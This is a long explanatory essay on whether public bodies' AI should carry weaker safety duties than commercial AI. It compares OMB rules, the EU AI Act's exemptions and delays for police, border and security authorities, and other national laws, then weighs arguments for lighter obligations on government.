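# Should government-operated AI face weaker safety obligations than commercial AI?

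## What government-operated AI is and how an obligation can be weaker

Government-operated AI is any AI system that a public body uses for its own functions, whether the body built the system, bought it or has a contractor run it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, lists summarising clinical data and running a voice bot for its call centres among its uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Private hospitals and call centres use much the same software. A safety obligation is a duty to test, document, monitor, secure, report on or stop using an AI system in order to prevent harm, including harm to rights and privacy. The question is whether a public body should owe less than a company that uses similar software.

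The question arises because the state makes the rules, enforces them and uses the technology. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI follows rules written by a legislature and enforced by a regulator, and it faces penalties if it breaks them. When a tax office uses AI to pick returns for audit, the state decides the office's duties, employs the inspectors, and bears the cost if the duties are heavy. Supporters of lighter rules point out that governments already answer to courts and voters. Opponents point out that governments have powers no company has, such as detention, and that nobody can switch to a different tax office.

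### Four hard cases

An AI system is government-operated if it serves a government function, regardless of who owns the computers or wrote the code.

If a public agency hires a company to run the software that decides who qualifies for a benefit, the system is still government-operated, because awarding the benefit is the agency's job. This holds even if the company employs the engineers and owns the servers. US federal policy also counts systems that contractors run for agencies. The current rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known by its number, M-25-21, is a memorandum that covers AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of" an agency. A rule that excluded contractors' work would miss a large share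 of federal AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details of development. The memorandum does not cover government-owned facilities that contractors operate, such as defence research laboratories, because the statute that defines an agency excludes them.

A state-owned company is a less obvious case. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned electric utility, sells power much as a private utility does. But the same statute counts government corporations as agencies, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 39 AI uses for the Authority. Its AI is government-operated because Congress gave it the job of supplying power to the region. A state-owned firm that builds a chatbot and sells it to anyone is better treated as a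 commercial provider, because the customers use the chatbot for their own purposes.

An intelligence analyst who queries a company's chatbot on a classified government network is doing the state's work, so the definition includes the system. But M-25-21 excludes AI that works as a component of a national security system, a legal category that covers intelligence, military command and similar work. The memorandum does apply when a clerk at the Department of Labor uses the same model. Commercial models are also used in military operations. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, through a contract with the software firm Palantir in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro.

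The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses it. An agency that trains and uses its own model is both, so if the law exempts the agency, nobody owes the developer's duties. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) put the share of federal uses that agencies developed themselves at about half, though in-house work usually means building an application rather than training a model from scratch. A model becomes government-operated AI when the agency starts to use it. Before then, the US rules in M-25-21 cover basic and applied research only if it aims at a particular application for agency use.

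### Five forms of weaker obligation

Lawmakers writing a rule have to decide whom it binds, what they must do, by when, who can change the rule, and what happens to those who break it. Each of these decisions can be used to weaken the obligations on public bodies.

The most direct way to weaken an obligation is to exclude a body or a use from the rule entirely. The European Commission's guide to the AI Act gives the example of systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which the Act exempts whether a ministry or a company does the work.

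Lawmakers can also relax a single duty and leave the rest in force. Under the EU AI Act, police and migration authorities must register their high-risk systems (AI used in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and policing), but in a part of the EU database that only supervisors can see.

An obligation can be weaker because it takes effect later. A 2026 European Union amendment gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance, while the main high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027.

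Using an internal standard instead of a law is a less obvious way to weaken an obligation, because the list of duties may look just as long. The leading example is M-25-21, a memo OMB wrote for the executive branch. OMB can withdraw the memo, as it did the previous version, and states in a footnote that the memo creates no rights for the public. Each agency's chief AI officer may also grant a recorded waiver exempting a given system from a required safeguard.

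Last, a public body may owe the same duty but face a weaker penalty for breaching it. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, a company that engages in a banned AI practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

These forms often occur together. M-25-21, for example, is an internal standard that also fully excludes some systems, including national security systems. Readers can identify a full exclusion by reading the statute, but they can't tell from the text alone whether an internal standard protects people less than a law would. That depends partly on whether agencies follow standards that they set and enforce among themselves.

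### Weaker and different

Public bodies also owe duties that most companies do not. An agency that cuts off a benefit generally has to give reasons and offer some kind of hearing. Freedom of information laws require agencies to disclose records to people who request them, while a private firm can usually refuse such requests without explanation. AI rules add to these duties. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires most agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year, and does not let them omit an entry to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. In the EU, public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Most private deployers need not, although the duty also covers private operators of public services and some credit and insurance uses.

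These duties protect people in different ways, so adding them up doesn't show that the state has the stronger obligations. Suppose a benefits system misreads the income of ten thousand claimants. A right to a hearing helps only the claimants who notice the error, understand it and appeal in time, while a test before launch might have caught the error for all of them. For this harm, an agency that must hold hearings but doesn't have to test has weaker obligations than a company that must test.

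A fair comparison therefore uses the same system and the same harm for both operators. The public body's obligation is weaker if a company running the system would have a duty that the body lacks, and none of the body's other duties, however many it has, would prevent the same harm.

The EU AI Act gives government bodies until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance, while new systems must comply as soon as the rules apply. The proper comparison, however, is with commercial systems of the same age, and these face a weaker obligation. For systems already in use when the high-risk rules take effect, the Act generally binds companies only if they later make significant changes to the design. A bank that leaves an old credit-scoring model unchanged may therefore never have to comply.

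### Who can advise, who can order and who can fine

Five oversight bodies, four of them American, matter most for what follows. One is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memoranda bind executive agencies. Its role in preparing the federal budget gives those agencies another reason to comply. OMB is also part of the White House, so it belongs to the branch of government it oversees.

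The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit body and is outside the executive branch. It can investigate and recommend, but it cannot compel an agency to act. In one review of federal AI requirements, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB, and asked fifteen agencies to correct or complete their lists of AI uses. Each inspector general audits a single agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress, but can also only make recommendations.

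The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies defend their networks. It can issue binding directives to them, such as an order to fix a known software flaw by a set date, but these do not apply to national security systems. None of these four American bodies can fine an agency.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is an independent authority that supervises the EU's own institutions, such as the Commission and the border agency Frontex, and can issue binding orders to them. When those institutions use AI, the EDPS takes the role that the AI Act otherwise gives to national regulators, under a definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties*. A separate article, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 100 Administrative Fines on Union Institutions, Bodies, Offices and Agencies*, gives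 the EDPS the power to fine them. The EDPS has no such authority over a French ministry or a German police force, which answer to regulators in their own countries.

### How much AI the US government uses

OMB's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact. The label applies when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, and OMB requires safeguards for uses that carry it.

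Press accounts differ on the growth in disclosed federal AI use since 2024. Government Executive reported a rise of 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different 2024 totals. On 17 December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025, OMB had updated it to 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. The update added the Departments of Justice, Transportation and Education and the National Credit Union Administration, whose 376 uses account for the entire difference between the two totals. The later count is the better base and gives growth of 69%.

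Even that figure overstates the change in what agencies do. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the cause was a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research uses that NASA had not listed before. Without NASA in either year, the growth is about 51%. Some of that growth probably also reflects clearer instructions from OMB, as Brookings notes.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 1,040 of the 3,611 uses as in operation. Another 1,479 had not yet gone into service, 440 were pilots, 314 had ended, and the rest had no stage given. The total also undercounts AI use, because OMB lets agencies report common commercial tools collectively. An office assistant that tens of thousands of employees use to draft documents may appear only as a ticked box on a separate form.

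The high-impact count needs similar care, because each agency decides which of its uses qualify. Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses out of 367. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of any agency, 447, but classed only two as high-impact. Agencies listed another 110 uses in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but judged that these uses were not, often reasoning that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the data, told FedScoop she found this definition "extremely narrow". It is also hard to apply when an official signs off on a suggestion made by software.

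The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems elsewhere in government and most basic research. It does not cover state and local governments, which run many of the police forces, schools and benefits offices that Americans deal with directly.

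## How AI rules exempt public bodies

The EU's AI Act binds public bodies by default. Its definitions of provider and deployer name public authorities alongside companies (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). A tax office that writes its own fraud detector has a provider's duties, even though it sells nothing. Most of the exemptions help armies, intelligence services, police and border guards, while a housing office or a state school gets little beyond extra time to comply.

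### The dates after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the digital omnibus. The main duties for high-risk systems had been due to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them for both companies and public bodies. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national regulators. The European Commission acknowledged that the European standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline.

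| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5 bans, including the limits on live face recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| New Article 5 bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as policing, benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
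| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Older AI components of the EU's large border and police databases | 31 December 2030 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. The last two deadlines, both for the public sector, fall well after that.

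### National security and foreign authorities

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so a company that uses AI to sort intercepted messages for an intelligence service is as exempt as the service itself, while a defence ministry that uses AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs has a much weaker claim. The exclusion also covers systems kept outside the EU if their output is used in the EU only for these purposes.

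*Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the lawmakers' guidance on systems that serve more than one purpose. (A recital explains a law's aims but is not binding.) A developer that sells a system to both armies and hospitals has to comply with the Act. If an intelligence service lends its software to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to the police use, and the police have to make sure the software complies. If an intelligence service buys a product made for the civilian market, the service's own use stays outside the Act.

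All of this depends on the distinction between national security, which the Act exempts, and public security, which it regulates. The Act defines law enforcement to include "preventing threats to public security", but it does not define national security. If a police unit and an intelligence service watch the same suspected bomb-maker through the same cameras, only the police unit has duties under the Act. A government that wants to avoid those duties has some reason to give the work to its intelligence service, or to describe it as national security work. The discussion of national security below covers how far the courts would allow this.

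Foreign authorities get a narrower exemption. The Act normally applies to operators outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. A US agency that ran a suspect's photograph through its own software and sent the result to a German prosecutor could therefore be a deployer. Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities, and some international organisations, when they use AI under an agreement on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state. They must provide adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights. The exemption does not cover cooperation on other matters, such as paying pensions to people who have moved abroad.

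### Police and border authorities

The Act covers police but relaxes several of their duties. The best-known exception is to Article 5's ban on live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which applies only to use for law enforcement purposes. In practice, the ban mostly affects cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Systems with a short delay also count as live. The ban does not cover a shop that scans its customers for its own purposes, although data protection law may stop it.

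Police use of live identification is banned unless a member state passes a law allowing it. Such a law can let police look for suspects in 16 types of serious crime, search for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, or try to prevent a terrorist attack or another threat to life. A judge or an independent administrative authority has to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must delete the data and the results. Police also have to notify the AI and data protection regulators.

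Part of the case for such conditions is that, as the European Commission points out, an error rate of 0.1% matters a great deal in a place like a railway station. If 200,000 people pass through a station in a day, a system with that rate would wrongly flag 200 of them.

The ban does not cover other police uses, such as matching faces against recorded footage. Article 26 requires police to get authorisation when they search this way for a suspect or a convicted person, but lets them request it up to 48 hours afterwards. They need no authorisation to make a first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, which is probably one of the most common reasons for a search. The ban also does not cover passport gates that check a traveller's face against the photograph in their passport. Article 5 forbids emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from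 a face or voice, only in workplaces and schools. A border officer who uses it while questioning a traveller breaks no ban, although the system would count as high-risk.

The omnibus's new ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material does not apply where national law gives someone a right to make such material. The preamble gives the example of authorities that generate it to investigate crimes. The exception can also protect people outside government who test whether a model will produce it.

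The Act also has a less-discussed exemption for face recognition. Article 14 requires that at least two people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, but not for shops. A mistaken match embarrasses a shopper but may put a suspect in a cell overnight, so on this point the Act allows the weaker safeguard where the harm is greater.

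#### Urgent use before approval

The provider of a high-risk system must normally complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. Under Article 46, a regulator can authorise use before the check is complete. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.46* lists the permitted grounds: public security, life and health, the environment, and the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. Both companies and ministries can apply. The authorisation is temporary, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

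Only law enforcement and civil protection authorities, such as a flood rescue service, may start using an AI system without the regulator's authorisation. The situation must be urgent and involve public security or an imminent threat to life, and they must request authorisation during the use or soon after it. If the regulator refuses, they have to stop immediately and discard the results. Discarding the results does much less for someone officers have already arrested than for someone on a list of names nobody has acted on yet.

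#### The register that the public cannot read

Providers must register most high-risk systems in a publicly searchable EU database. Police, migration and border systems go in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can access, and their entries are shorter, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. *Annex II*, a copy of the forms from the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the omitted items.

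A provider that sells to the police leaves the description of the system's data and how it works out of its register entry. A police force leaves out the summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and its data protection assessment, both of which a benefits office has to enter. The regulator should still receive the results of the rights assessment directly from the police. Journalists, researchers and defence lawyers lose more, because they cannot look up whether a force uses a given system and so may not know to ask about it.

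Article 49 hides the existence of every system in this category, along with its technical details. Secrecy is plausibly useful in some of these cases, since a smuggler who knew which signals a border system checks for could avoid them. But lawmakers could have made each system's name, purpose and operator public and kept only the rest secret.

The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but not Section 5, which contains Articles 46 and 49. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46* says that article comes into force on 2 August 2026. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so the register and the emergency procedure have little to apply to until December 2027.

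#### Transparency

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. Each duty has an exception for uses that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. An undercover officer investigating online abuse can therefore use a chatbot that poses as a teenager. The exception does not cover services for the public, so if the police put a chatbot on their website for reporting burglaries, they must make clear that it is a chatbot.

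These exceptions apply when a law authorises the use. The exceptions for chatbots, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation also require safeguards for the rights of others, while those for marking AI-generated content and for deepfakes do not. The exceptions are easier to defend than the closed register because disclosure would usually defeat the use. For example, a police force can tell the public that it owns chatbot software without ending an operation, but it can't tell a suspect that the other party is a chatbot.

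### Extra time for the public sector

Article 111 sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The omnibus kept this date from the original Act but postponed the general start date, which shortened the gap between the two from four years to two years and eight months.

The extra time also covers systems that governments have not yet bought. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, eligibility depends on when the provider first sold that type and model. A police force could buy a system in 2029 that its maker first sold in early 2027, and neither would have to comply until August 2030, provided the design stayed the same. Vendors who want to sell to governments under the later deadline therefore have a reason to get products onto the market before 2 December 2027.

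The latest compliance deadline, 31 December 2030, applies to AI components of the EU's large shared databases that go into service before 2 August 2027. These databases include the Schengen Information System, which police use for alerts on wanted and missing people, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. Most of the databases hold records on foreign nationals, who cannot vote for the governments that run them, so the usual argument that public bodies answer to voters is weakest for these systems.

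The bans in Article 5 apply to old systems as well as new ones, so neither deadline lets a police force keep running a system for a prohibited purpose.

### Who asked for the exemptions

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The governments of the member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, widened this exclusion to defence and national security in their joint position of December 2022. The European Parliament, by contrast, voted in June 2023 to ban live face recognition in public spaces, with no exception for the police. The deal reached in December 2023 kept the governments' security exclusion and gave the police exceptions to the face recognition ban.

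Investigate Europe, a consortium of journalists, reported in January 2025 that France had led the governments' campaign. Its reporters used internal records of the negotiations, including closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. They wrote that French officials pressed for the national security exclusion and for looser limits on police use of AI, with support from several other governments. France was expanding its own use of the technology at the time. A 2023 French law let the authorities test software around the Paris Olympics that scanned camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, though the law ruled out face recognition.

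Records like these are good evidence of who asked for an exemption, but they don't show that France obtained it alone, because the text also needed votes from a large majority of governments and the Parliament's consent. They are also relevant to how far the exemptions should be treated as a considered judgment about risk, because the interior ministries and security services that benefit belong to the governments that negotiated them, and much of the negotiation took place in private.

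### Duties that fall more heavily on public bodies

Outside security work, the Act requires somewhat more of public bodies than of most companies. The main extra requirement is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which public bodies must carry out, as must some lenders and insurers and private operators of public services. *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of these services. A town council that uses AI to sort job applications must do the assessment, while an ordinary employer using the same software need not.

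The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also identify the groups of people affected and the specific harms they might suffer. It covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the regulator. The duty does not cover AI that controls infrastructure such as water or electricity supply, even when a city runs the supply.

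Because Article 27 is in one of the postponed sections, the duty starts on 2 December 2027. The omnibus also made the duty lighter. A deployer that has already carried out a data protection impact assessment can copy the relevant parts or refer to them, and the Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to simplify the rest. These changes could reduce duplicated work, but they could also lead officials to fill in the form by habit.

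Unlike a right to a hearing, the assessment may catch a fault before it harms anyone. But deployers assess their own projects, and the regulator receives the results without having to approve them. Article 27 does not forbid an office to go ahead after finding a serious risk. The assessment's value will depend on whether regulators read the results and whether officials are willing to record objections to a project their own minister wants.

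Public deployers, unlike private ones, must also register their use of a high-risk system. Article 26 gives them a small role in policing their suppliers, because they may not use a system if they find that its provider has failed to register it.

### One face-matching system, four operators

Suppose a company sells software that compares faces on live camera feeds with a watchlist, and four customers buy it after December 2027. The design is new, so the extra time allowed for older systems doesn't apply. Whenever the developer sells the product on the civilian market, it has the same basic duties: to manage risks, use suitable data, document the system and pass a conformity assessment. The customers' duties differ a good deal.

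The AI Act does not ban a supermarket from using biometric data to recognise people it has caught stealing, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data so tightly that the supermarket may have no lawful way to do it. Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for using such a system. If the use is lawful, the supermarket must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works, inform the people affected and have two people confirm each match. It does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment or register its use of the system.

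A police force that wants to put the same software on cameras in a shopping street can do so only under a national law, for one of the listed purposes and with authorisation. It must also complete a rights assessment and register its use in the closed section of the database. National law may release it from the two-person check. The force can't avoid the limits on live use by moving its cameras into the supermarket, because a privately owned shop open to everyone also counts as a publicly accessible space.

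A security firm that runs the cameras for the police under a contract faces the same limits on live use as the police, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on their behalf. The duty to register also covers anyone acting on behalf of a public authority. Who has to carry out the rights assessment depends on who controls the system. If officers decide when to use it and whom to put on the watchlist, the police force is the deployer. If the firm makes those decisions, it is probably a deployer too, as a private provider of a public service. If the contract is vague about who decides, each side may assume that the other has done the assessment.

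An intelligence service that buys the software to follow suspected foreign agents has no duties under the Act. It still benefits from the developer's testing because the product was made for the civilian market, but it would lose that benefit if it ordered a version only for its own use. If it lets the police use the software to search for a burglar, the Act's duties for police apply to that search.

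| Operator | Live matching in a public place | Rights assessment | Registers its use | Two people confirm a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | No AI Act ban, but data protection law may forbid it | No | No | Yes |
| Police force | Only for listed purposes, with a national law and authorisation | Yes | Yes, in the closed section | Yes, unless the law lifts the duty |
| Contractor for the police | Same limits as the police | Yes, by the police or the contractor | Yes, in the closed section | Same as the police |
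| Intelligence service | No limit in the Act | No | No | No |

The police force therefore has more duties than the supermarket, and some of them, such as getting a judge's authorisation, are stricter than any the Act places on a shop. But its safeguard against one harm, a false match that leads to someone being stopped, may be weaker. The widest gap is between the police and the intelligence service, because the AI Act doesn't protect a person whom the intelligence service wrongly identifies. That person must rely on whatever protection national law offers.

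### Other national and international rules

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Unusually, the convention is stricter on public authorities than on private companies. It applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, while for the rest of the private sector each state can either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures. As is common in AI rules, states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is outside it entirely. Security activities must still respect international human rights law, which already binds those states.

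South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, excludes AI that serves only national defence or national security. Most of its duties fall on AI business operators, a term that can include state bodies when they do business in the AI industry. It is less clear whether the term includes a ministry that only uses AI for its own decisions. The Act's list of high-impact AI covers government decisions such as who qualifies for a public service, which shows that lawmakers considered such decisions risky. The Act also requires state bodies to give preference to high-impact products that have undergone an impact assessment, which is a weaker requirement than carrying out an assessment themselves.

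Canada tried to regulate commercial and government AI separately. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have set duties for companies and expressly excluded federal government institutions, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Federal departments have been under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It requires them to score the likely impact of an automated system, publish the result, tell people that a machine is involved and explain the decision. For systems with the greatest impact, a human has to make the final decision.

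After the bill failed, Canadian departments had written AI duties that companies did not. But the directive is an internal standard. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, issued it and can amend it without a vote in Parliament, and the government handles breaches itself. Canada is evidence that a government can set itself more detailed rules than it manages to pass for industry, but not that departments follow those rules.

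### The United States

American states have mostly regulated either the companies that build the most powerful models or the organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take the first approach, requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law imposes duties on a state agency that uses a large developer's model to process unemployment claims or on a supermarket that uses one to answer customers, so both laws treat public and private users alike.

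SB 53 makes one exception for government. It requires developers to plan for catastrophic risk, but its definition of that risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. A developer therefore need not assess the risks of a federal agency's lawful use of its model, however dangerous that use is. California could not easily have put this duty on the agency instead, because the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations without the consent of Congress.

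In Texas, by contrast, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI but places no such general duty on companies outside healthcare. It also forbids state and local government bodies to use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It limits their use of AI to identify people from biometric data without consent. The Act's definition of a government body excludes public universities and hospital districts. The Texas legislature was generally sceptical of regulating AI companies, and its law suggests that distrust of regulation can lead to stricter rules for the state than for business.

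Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the legislature later delayed and reworked, originally left it unclear whether government agencies had to comply. It covered decisions about essential government services, as well as jobs, loans and housing. But it put the duties on persons "doing business" in the state, a phrase that fits a bank much better than a welfare department. A claimant harmed by a faulty benefits system would first have had to argue that the law applied.

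The federal measures of 2026 are aimed at AI companies: a June order on testing models before release, the companies' voluntary commitments in the White House Accord in September, and an October rule on incident reporting. These measures can make the models that agencies buy safer, but they do not cover what an agency does with a model afterwards, such as connecting it to incomplete records or letting it rank claimants for investigation. OMB's memoranda cover federal agencies' use of AI, and the executive branch writes those for itself.

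## The argument for lighter obligations on government

Few people defend the whole case for placing lighter safety obligations on government than on companies, but ministers, scholars and officials have defended parts of it. Together, these parts form an argument with six premises.

1. Public bodies already answer to voters, legislatures, courts and disclosure laws.
2. They serve a public purpose and have no profit motive to cut corners.
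3. They reliably follow the standards they set for themselves.
4. Outside penalties do not work on them.
5. Added duties delay public services and defence.
6. Constitutional limits stop one branch or level of government from regulating another.

Someone could accept the conclusion without accepting every premise. If new duties seriously damaged public services, for example, it would matter less whether agencies follow their own standards. But a premise supports the conclusion only if it is true and distinguishes governments from companies. If a test costs a bank as much as it costs a tax office, the cost is a reason to lighten the duty for both.

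### Accountability to voters and courts

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a British technology minister, argued in the House of Lords in December 2024 that data protection law already covered much of what a bill on government algorithms would require, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024). The bill, introduced by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, would have made public authorities assess an automated system's impact before using it, publish a record of it and tell the people it affected. Data protection law already gives people a right to learn of a significant decision that a machine made alone, to challenge it and to have a human review it. They can also complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which can impose penalties. The bill had reached the House of Commons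 by September 2025 but was not yet law, according to UK Parliament.

These protections help a harmed person only if that person can find out that an agency used AI, take the agency to court and win.

Voters can sometimes easily find out that a government system has made a mistake. In 2020 the British government cancelled England's school-leaving exams because of Covid-19, and the exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning and could see that many grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. The government abandoned the algorithm within a week. Few regulators could have acted as fast, so this is good evidence that voters can discipline a government over a visible mistake that affects many families at once.

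Most government systems are much harder to notice. According to Parallel Parliament, Clement-Jones told the Lords that councils' algorithms had secretly given fraud risk scores to about 540,000 people applying for help with housing costs or local tax, a figure he took from the campaign group Big Brother Watch. A claimant whose payment arrives late has no particular reason to suspect that a score was involved. The right that Jones described may not help, because it covers decisions made solely by machine, and officials usually use a score only to decide whom to investigate.

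The British government does have a public register of algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Clement-Jones said it opened in 2022 with six records and had apparently gained only three more by the time of the debate. A few weeks later, Jones (2025) wrote to another peer that the government had published 14 new ones, which brought the total to the 23 reported in Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*. Over a year earlier, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had found more than 55 automated systems in the public sector. The register is compulsory for central government departments but only recommended for councils, which ran the fraud scores.

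US agencies disclose far more AI uses, but the entries are often incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring or how to appeal.

A person who does find out may be blocked by sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. The US government has consented to some kinds of lawsuit. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a person can ask a court to set aside an agency's unlawful decision, but can't get damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims for damages when federal employees are negligent, but excludes "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve a policy judgment. If a faulty fraud detector cut off someone's benefits, the agency could argue that its decision about how much to test the detector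 was discretionary.

That defence is much weaker when the law tells an agency exactly what to do. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that officials have no discretion to break a specific mandatory rule. A binding duty to test AI would therefore make negligent agencies easier to sue. Exempting an agency from that duty weakens the lawsuits that supposedly make the duty unnecessary, which is a serious problem for the accountability premise.

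People do win some of these cases. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP, 2023) described its long history of fighting automated systems that unlawfully deny people benefits. In Britain, the Home Office agreed in 2020 to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applications, after campaigners challenged it as racially biased. But winning can take a long time. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and the state seized wages and tax refunds from some of them. They sued in 2015, but Michigan's highest court did not confirm until 2022 that they could seek damages from the state, which then settled for $20 million.

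Companies are hard to hold to account too, as a defender of the premise could reply. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software may never learn why, and few can afford a lawsuit. This difficulty is one of the reasons legislators gave companies safety obligations. Data protection law and its regulator, the protections Jones relied on most, also cover both companies and public bodies. A government can therefore operate under the same law as business, which is a reason for equal obligations.

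### Public purpose and the pressure to cut corners

The premise about public purpose has some support in research on why people work for government. In 1990 the American scholars James Perry and Lois Wise argued that a wish to serve the public draws many people to government, and that organisations employing such people need to rely less on financial incentives. Incentives also differ, because a company that skips a safety test can keep the money it saves, while a benefits manager who skips one usually gains nothing personally.

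But officials have other reasons to skip the test. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) explains why following a rule can be harder for a public manager than for a private one. A firm can often pass the expense on to its customers, as long as its competitors have to follow the rule too. A public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or charges, or take the money from something else voters want. Public bodies also tend to serve people whom private firms turn away, which makes their work harder to begin with.

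A public purpose can itself be a reason to break rules. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, and Patricia Rachal argued this in a 1977 essay, National Affairs' *Can the government regulate itself?*, about one agency having to change another's behaviour. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, summarises their examples. The Tennessee Valley Authority had a worse environmental record than most private utilities because its mission was to supply cheap power, and pollution controls would have raised the price. The Boston Housing Authority broke the housing code many times and cited its duty to keep rents low. Officials at both agencies could sincerely say that they were serving the poor.

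Deadlines have a similar effect on AI projects, even when the officials running them are not trying to make a profit. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) described buying a system that helps communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long for them to meet key deadlines, so they used an existing one that did not let them require the vendor to test the system after the purchase. Officials on Maven, a military project that analyses imagery, said the Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. They later found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed.

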